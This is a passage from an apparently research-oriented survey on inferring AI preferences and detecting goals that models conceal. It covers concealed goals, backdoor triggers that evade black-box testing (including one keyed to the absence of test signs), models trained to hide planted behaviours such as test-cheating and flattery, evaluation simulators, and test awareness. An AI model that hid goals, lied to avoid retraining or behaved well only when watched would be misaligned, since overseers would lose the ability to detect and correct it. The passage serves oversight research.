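Slama and colleagues also gave the models longer tasks in which they could use tools: 53 from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 16 from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Each model did every task five times for each of its five favourite and five least favourite entities. Success rates did not differ significantly between the two groups. But if the rates were near 50% and every run was independent, only differences above about 4 percentage points on GAIA and 7 on Cybench would be statistically significant, so an effect like the one on BoolQ would be far too small to detect.

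### Offering a model what it prefers

For *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman built a test around effort. They used seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The outcomes came from four domains. Three involved saving lives, of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species. The fourth consisted of political policies. The experiment had these steps:

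1. Collect forced choices between outcomes in one domain and fit a Thurstonian model. The fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.
2. Pick one outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and one from the bottom third.
3. Give the model the same writing task twice, as part of a competition. One prompt says that if the text wins, a sponsor will fund the preferred outcome, and the other names the dispreferred one.
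4. Show both texts to three other language models, in both orders and without the sponsor's offer. Each judge picks the better text or declares a tie, and the majority decides.

The tasks were essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. Each combination of model, task and domain had 75 pairs of texts, for a total of 8,400 pairs. The judges reached a decision on 3,865 of them.

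The texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the decided pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage for the preferred outcome. By comparison, if each outcome's utility has a standard deviation of 1 in the Thurstonian model, the average utility gap of 2.18 implies that a model asked to choose between the outcomes would pick the preferred one about 94% of the time.

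A result near 50% would be uninformative if the models couldn't write any better or the judges couldn't tell when they did. Zhou and Ackerman therefore used the same tasks and judges for several other comparisons.

| Texts compared | Share won by the first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Told to make the greatest effort, or not | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
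| Told "you are world-class" or "you are skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |
| Preferred outcome or care at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7% to 51.4% |

Telling the models to try harder improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations. It made the texts longer and their vocabulary more varied, so the judges were responding to real differences. The models wrote worse for the harmful outcomes, which developers had probably trained them to avoid, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. This shows that the sponsor's offer can affect the writing. The last row rules out the explanation that the models were already writing as well as they could for every outcome, because telling them to try harder produced better writing than the prompt about the hospital did.

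Larger utility gaps didn't reliably produce larger effects either. Zhou and Ackerman divided the pairs into ten groups by gap size, and the preferred side won between 46.9% and 57.3% of the time, with no steady rise as the gap grew. The group with the largest gaps had the highest figure, but that excess came from the policies and appears to reflect worse writing for low-ranked policies rather than better writing for high-ranked ones. The lowest-ranked policies included a nationwide abortion ban and wider use of the death penalty, so some may have had the same effect as the harmful outcomes.

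Letting the models reason before they wrote essays didn't change the results. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, they solved 57.7% of problems for a preferred outcome, 59.5% for a dispreferred one and 57.3% with no incentive. The programming results are weaker evidence than the essay results, because telling the models to try harder didn't raise their programming scores.

### What the missing effect can show

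At the upper end of the confidence interval, preferred outcomes would win 53.6% of decided pairs, 3.6 points above chance. The instruction to try harder raised that share by 26.8 points, so the average effect of a preferred outcome is probably at most about one-seventh as large. The experiment could still have missed a smaller effect. On BoolQ, the most responsive model gained about one correct answer in 150. If a preferred outcome changed the winner in one decided pair out of 150, its share would be 50.7%, which is well inside the interval, so the two sets of results are compatible.

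No comparison in the table shows that a sponsor's offer can improve the model's writing, although the harmful outcomes show that an offer can make it worse. The instructions to try harder and to be world-class don't fill this gap, because they tell the model how to write, whereas an offer gives it only a reason to write well. A model might therefore ignore every promised reward in this setting, whatever its preferences.

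Nahum and colleagues found some evidence that stated consequences can increase effort. When they told models that failure would cost money, responses became longer, and for four of the five models, quality rose more than when they said success would earn money. However, a threat may simply signal that the task is important. Discouraging prompts lowered quality more reliably, but one of them included the phrase "no point in trying hard", which is nearly an instruction to make less effort.

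The models may also have doubted that a sponsor would save 60 giraffes because of an essay. The results for harmful outcomes are some evidence against this explanation, but a model with a trained aversion to bioweapons could write worse when the word appears, whether or not it believes the offer. A system that deliberately concealed its goals could also produce the same null result by writing equally well for every outcome.

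### Three explanations

One explanation is that comparisons measure only a disposition to answer in a certain way. A language model is trained on a lot of text about which outcomes people consider good, and it can rank outcomes consistently without being motivated by any of them. This explains why the measured preferences accurately predict further comparisons but have almost no effect on writing. It also explains the donation advice, which is another judgment about the same entities. It explains the refusals and two models' reading scores less well, unless those come from separate habits.

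The models might instead have real goals that the writing tasks gave them no way to express. Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may create such strong pressure to do well on any task that preferences hardly show. A conscientious translator works equally hard for clients she likes and dislikes, yet her opinions may decide how she votes. If the models are similar, writing quality would be a poor measure of their preferences. But the models were able to try harder, and they wrote worse for harmful outcomes, so helpfulness training hadn't made them write equally well regardless of the outcome.

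Third, a preference may govern behaviour in some domains and not in others. Abels and colleagues found signs of this when they compared preferences measured with standard questionnaires and allocation tasks to those inferred from play in games. Without any instructions about what to value, every model put a high weight on the environment in the questionnaires and tasks and a much lower one in the games. The models also appeared to put more weight on a partner's payoff in the first kind of test than in the games. Both measures came from choices, so the difference isn't only between stated preferences and effort.

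For the outcomes Zhou and Ackerman tested, the simplest explanation of the measured preferences is a disposition to answer in certain ways, and an overseer shouldn't treat such a ranking as a list of goals without further evidence. Their conclusion that seemingly misaligned preferences are "not necessarily a safety concern" is reasonable for writing quality, but it is less reassuring for a model that gives advice, because biased judgments can harm people even if no desire underlies them. They also did not test the latest frontier models, and none of the tasks let a model bring about an outcome through its own actions.

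A more decisive experiment would give an assistant the chance to act on its preferences. Suppose it has to order office supplies, and two suppliers offer the same goods at the same price. One gives its profits to a cause the assistant ranks highly, and the other to a cause it ranks low. The user never asks which cause it prefers. Researchers could then raise the price at the supplier that funds the higher-ranked cause, or make ordering from it take more steps. If the assistant still chose that supplier, a habit of answering questions would not explain its choice.

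The assistant's choice of supplier could still depend on something correlated with its ranking of the two causes, such as how controversial each one is. To test this, researchers could train a copy of the assistant on comparisons alone until its ranking reversed, then repeat the experiment. Slama and colleagues propose a related test in which researchers alter the model's activations directly.

| What changes after the ranking reverses | Explanation it supports |
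|---|---|
| Only answers to comparisons and similar questions | A disposition to answer |
| Costly choices of supplier, but not writing quality | A goal that the writing tasks gave no outlet |
| Costly choices about some subjects but not others, with equal opportunity to act | A preference that depends on the domain |

Researchers would have to say beforehand in which domains they expect the choices to change, because otherwise the third explanation could fit almost any pattern of results.

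## Searching for goals a system conceals

A system that wants to hide a goal could answer every comparison as a harmless system would. Suppose the delivery agent secretly wants to divert parcels to a rival firm. It expects an agent with weights of 1 for speed and 3 for safety to seem acceptable, so it answers every question about delivery plans as that agent would. The overseer can find the angle of the arrow, about 72 degrees, as precisely as they like. The answers are transitive, and the fitted weights predict held-out choices. The overseer has correctly identified the rule the agent uses to answer, but not its goal of diverting parcels.

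In general, comparisons cannot expose a concealed goal if, for every allowed query $q$ and every answer $a$,

$$P_{\text{concealing}}(a \mid q) = P_{\text{harmless}}(a \mid q).$$

The two systems are then in the same equivalence class, so more queries, better queries and a better noise model can't distinguish them. But unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's minimiser of $-R$, the concealing agent will behave differently from its harmless counterpart once it has a chance to divert a parcel. It also differs from a model that can't report its own states accurately, because it gives false answers only where the truth would count against it.

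To find a goal that a system conceals, an overseer needs to give the system choices with real consequences, know about its training, or have white-box access. Each helps, but none is a complete solution.

### Making false answers costly

In a Vickrey auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at $100 should bid $100. Bidding less would not lower the price if they win, but could lose them the painting at a price they would have accepted. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that this works only if the auctioneer actually hands over the painting.

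An overseer could similarly promise to carry out some of the delivery agent's choices. Suppose the agent's true favourite is worth $g$ more to it than the alternative, and it believes the overseer will carry out its choice with probability $r$. Revealing the preference would cost it $K$, perhaps because the overseer would retrain it. If the agent maximises expected utility, it lies when

$$K > r\,g.$$

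With $K = 10$, $g = 2$ and $r = 0.5$, the agent loses 1 by lying and avoids a loss of 10. Raising $g$ to 30 would make honesty worthwhile, but the overseer would then have to give a possibly dangerous system something it badly wants. Carrying out only one randomly selected choice in 500 is easier, but it reduces $r$ to 0.002. The agent may also suspect that it is being tested and that the overseer won't keep the promise, which lowers $r$ further. Attaching real consequences to choices therefore works best for revealing preferences that the system has little reason to hide.

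### Behaviour that depends on a rare context

A system may also behave harmlessly unless the context contains a certain feature, called a trigger. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong black-box tests of such a system can be. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of test contexts that contain a trigger, $\delta$ the share in deployment, and $L$ the additional harm when a trigger is present, on a scale from 0 to 1.

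The argument compares two models. One is safe, and the other gives exactly the same outputs except on triggers. An evaluator must estimate the additional harm the model will cause on average in deployment, which is 0 for the safe model and $\delta L$ for the unsafe one. The chance that $m$ random test contexts all miss the trigger is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. When that happens, both models have produced the same record, so the evaluator has to give the same estimate for both. Any estimate is wrong by at least half of $\delta L$ on average over the two models. Srivastava's proof uses a looser step and concludes that, whatever the method of estimation, the expected error for at least one of the models is no smaller than

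$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Suppose a trigger is present in 1 of 1,000 test contexts:

| Random contexts tested | Chance of meeting the trigger at least once |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 4,606 | 99% |

If the same trigger appears in half of deployment contexts and $L$ is 1, the true harm is either 0 or 0.5. After 100 tests, the expected error for one of the two models is still at least 0.11.

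The 3,000 contexts have to be different. The protocol of Mazeika and colleagues collects about 179,000 replies per model, all to the same kind of prompt. If the trigger is having access to a company's email, none of those replies would reveal it. The overseer also has to notice the trigger's effect. If 10% of a model's answers are random errors, 3,000 answers contain about 300 errors, and the trigger adds only about three surprising answers to those. The two-model argument leaves out this difficulty by assuming that the safe and unsafe models never give the same output on a trigger.

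Bisection works only because each answer rules out half of the remaining range. Srivastava constructs a case in which adaptive querying does not help. A hidden function assigns every possible context a random number between 0 and 1, and a context is a trigger if its number is below $\varepsilon$. Learning that one context is not a trigger gives no information about any other, so each new question has the same chance of success however the overseer chooses it. The probability that $m$ questions find a trigger is therefore at most $m\varepsilon$. For 100 questions and a trigger in 1 of 1,000 contexts, this bound is 10%.

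This result is of limited concern because users will also rarely meet triggers that are scattered at random. The lower bound on the evaluator's error is then at most $\varepsilon L/4$, or 0.00025 in this example. Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a trigger that is common in deployment but that even adaptive testers can't find. The trigger works like a password that the model can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The key holder can put it in every deployment prompt, but a tester has almost no chance of guessing it. The proof relies on standard but unproven assumptions, and on testers being unable to compute the function the model uses to check the password.

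Srivastava says that these worst cases don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. The paper's everyday examples are a self-driving car tested almost entirely without snow and a language model tested with few toxic messages. An overseer who thinks of snow can test the car in snow. Triggers that arise in ordinary training are probably also meaningful conditions like snow, because training gives a network little reason to select contexts at random.

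A more realistic danger is a model triggered by the absence of any sign of a test. That trigger could be missing from every evaluation and present in every real conversation. In that case $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1$, and the lower bound stays at $L/4$ however many questions the overseer asks.

White-box access allows the overseer to look for the internal state that accompanies a trigger. Suppose a probe flags 90% of contexts with a trigger and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If it flags 13.5% of deployment contexts, the share $p$ that contain a trigger satisfies

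$$0.9p + 0.05(1-p) = 0.135,$$

so $p$ is 10%. By Srivastava's formula, about 55,000 contexts from deployment and as many from evaluation are enough to estimate the average harm to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

That figure is too optimistic when triggers are rare in tests. The proof estimates the harm of triggered behaviour from the evaluation contexts as if all of them were informative about it. With a trigger in 1 of 1,000 contexts, the probe would flag about 50 contexts with triggers and 2,700 without. The method also requires contexts from deployment. If the overseer can observe the harm there directly, about 740 cases would give the same accuracy without a probe. A probe is more useful when the harm is hard to see in the output, or when the overseer wants to prevent an action. But building one usually requires examples of the triggered state, which an overseer who has never found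 the trigger won't have.

### Auditing models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how often an auditor can find behaviours that researchers have planted. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B into 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the models subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Others cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Still others give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic but treat everyone else normally.

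The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 documents that described it. Many of the models then disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They did this with examples of responses that revealed nothing, and for half of the models they also penalised responses that disclosed the behaviour.

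The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The auditor investigated every target 16 times with each tool.

| Addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
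| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues text outside the chat format. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the target's reply. With scaffolding, another language model writes many varied prompts for the tool, and the auditor receives all the results.

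Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents without penalties for confessing, but in only 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations with such penalties. On the latter models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. These figures may overstate the auditor's success, since a list of ten guesses could easily include a common fault such as flattery.

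Scaffolded black-box tools beat white-box tools partly because the scaffolding carried out steps that the auditor often skipped. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had a text completion tool without scaffolding, it didn't use the tool at all in two-thirds of runs. The results from white-box tools were also harder to interpret. For the model that cheated on programming problems, one tool found activations related to the input and output formats of programming contests, and the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of testing for cheating. Steering towards honesty made some models confess to things they hadn't done, and the auditor followed these false leads.

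The ranking therefore shows how well this auditor used each tool, not how much information each tool can provide. The ranking also depends on how the researchers planted the behaviours. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may reproduce them when it continues a text, and scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group. If a goal arose in ordinary training, there might be no such documents. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which of their training methods best represents future frontier models.

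Their experiment also gives some evidence that real triggers can be easier to find than in the worst case. In ordinary chat, the auditor rarely discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. But with scaffolded user sampling, the target generated users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed this lead and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. This method could not expose Srivastava's unsafe model, because that model is identical to a safe one until it meets the trigger.

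None of the tools was built around comparison queries, but such queries would be a good way to follow up such a lead. The overseer could ask the model which of two research plans is better, saying that the first plan's author works at Anthropic, then ask again saying that the second plan's author does.

In an earlier audit, from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues used human teams who didn't know what they were looking for. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams discovered the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. Sheshadri and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 audit by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. The Marks audit had too few teams and models to give a reliable success rate, and people can't repeat an audit once they know the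 answer. AuditBench solves both problems, but its behaviours come from narrow fine-tuning, which may make them easier to find than goals that emerge more gradually.

### Asking another model about the activations

One of the white-box tools in AuditBench was an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers, such as questions about a model's instructions and about the text surrounding a given word. The overseer records an activation vector $v$ from the suspect model and adds it to the oracle's own activations $h$ at a placeholder word:

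$$h' = h + \|h\|\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as $h$. The overseer then asks the oracle a question in ordinary language. The oracle writes the answer rather than the suspect model, so training the suspect model to deny something is not enough to control that answer.

Karvonen and colleagues tried this on models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On models that followed hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier white-box method scored 52%. The oracle also did better than black-box methods on two of the three kinds of secret tested.

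An oracle that names the right word 21% of the time is still usually wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues note that it often answers even when its confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) suggests using calibrated confidence scores to set aside doubtful answers, but warns that an oracle can be confidently wrong. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to mention a goal is therefore weak evidence that the goal is absent.

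Oracles also allow comparison queries on activations. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers ask an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. They compare the oracle's logits for the two words, then repeat the question with the options reversed and average the results. This reduces the oracle's position bias, but it doesn't show that the oracle's answer matches the model's belief.

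### When correct feedback rewards honesty

Developers might try to avoid the problem by training a system to report honestly on everything it knows, including things the developers can't check. This is called eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl and colleagues study it using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show how variables, including an agent's decisions and its reward, affect one another. An arrow into a decision represents information the agent has when it decides. A fact the developers can't observe has no arrow directly to the reward, because their feedback can't depend directly on it.

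Suppose an agent has to say which of two parcels is more badly damaged. Its answer is truthful if it names the right parcel, and honest if it names the one it thinks is more likely to be right. If the evaluator can see the truth and rewards correct answers, the agent does best by answering honestly. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honest answers are also truthful once an agent is capable enough and has enough information.

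The difficulty arises when the evaluator can't always see the truth. Suppose it sees only photographs of the boxes, not their contents:

| Situation | More badly damaged | Evaluator's judgment | Honest answer | Answer that predicts the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: A is dented and its contents are broken | A | A | A | A |
| Later: A is dented, but only B's contents are broken | B | A | B | A |

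Friedl and colleagues call an agent that gives the answers in the last column an evaluation simulator. The simulator and the honest agent both receive full reward during training, so even perfectly correct feedback doesn't favour the honest one. If nothing else in the training method favours one agent over the other, and the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training, the method may produce the simulator.

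The outcome is worse if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, because the simulator then earns more reward than the honest agent. Under the theorem's assumptions, every fully capable agent becomes a simulator. Random mistakes may do less damage, because the agent can't learn to predict them.

When there are no mistakes in training, the theorem shows only that a simulator is possible, not that it is likely. Real training methods may favour some solutions, such as simpler ones, but it is unclear whether honesty is simpler than predicting the evaluator. Friedl and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods could provide feedback that doesn't depend only on behaviour. They also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world using the same variables, which may not be true for a very different kind of mind.

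The same ambiguity limits what an overseer can infer from knowing how developers trained a system. If the delivery agent's cameras never failed during training, the agent received the same reward for delivering parcels on time as for appearing to do so.

Questions about preferences are particularly difficult because developers can't observe a model's preferences directly. If they reward answers that sound harmless, the model may learn to name the outcome they would approve of, whatever its goals. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this problem by training known weights into their models, so they could reward accurate reports. But a model that learned to report those weights could still misreport a goal that nobody had deliberately given it.

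### Models that recognise tests

Reports from 2026 show that leading models often recognise tests. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. But according to the AI publication Transformer, Astra mentioned being tested in its written reasoning much more often than Sol did. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. OpenAI also acknowledges that awareness of tests limits what its evaluations can show.

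Anthropic reports significant rates of test awareness in Claude Mythos 5 and says that the model doesn't always express it. Counting the replies in which a model mentions a test can therefore underestimate how often it recognises one. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed test awareness significantly more than earlier models did.

A model may recognise a test without behaving differently. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence about the effect on behaviour. One study it reviews found that expressed awareness had little effect on open-weight reasoning models. Others found that it increased refusals in Kimi K2.5 and that reasoning about being tested reduced covert misbehaviour.

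Anthropic tested the effect of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing activations associated with it. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reports modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse. This could mean that the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as cautious with real users.

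Preference queries may be especially easy to recognise as tests. Users rarely ask an assistant whether it would prefer to receive a kayak or prevent an asteroid strike. A model that answers differently when it recognises a test could therefore give a consistent ranking across thousands of such questions, even if that ranking doesn't hold elsewhere. The experiments on test awareness measured refusals and misconduct, so they don't show how much this awareness changes a ranking of outcomes.

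An overseer with white-box access could investigate this by fitting utilities three times: once normally, once while suppressing activations associated with test awareness, and once after a random change of the same size to the activations. If suppressing test awareness changed the ranking much more than the random change did, the overseer should not rely on the original ranking. An unchanged ranking would be less informative, because the suppression might not remove awareness that the model doesn't express. According to thezvi, Anthropic's intervention reduced the awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 expressed, but in at least some cases had little effect on unexpressed awareness. The overseer should also include the same choices in ordinary work, such as ordering office supplies, where the model has less reason to suspect a test.
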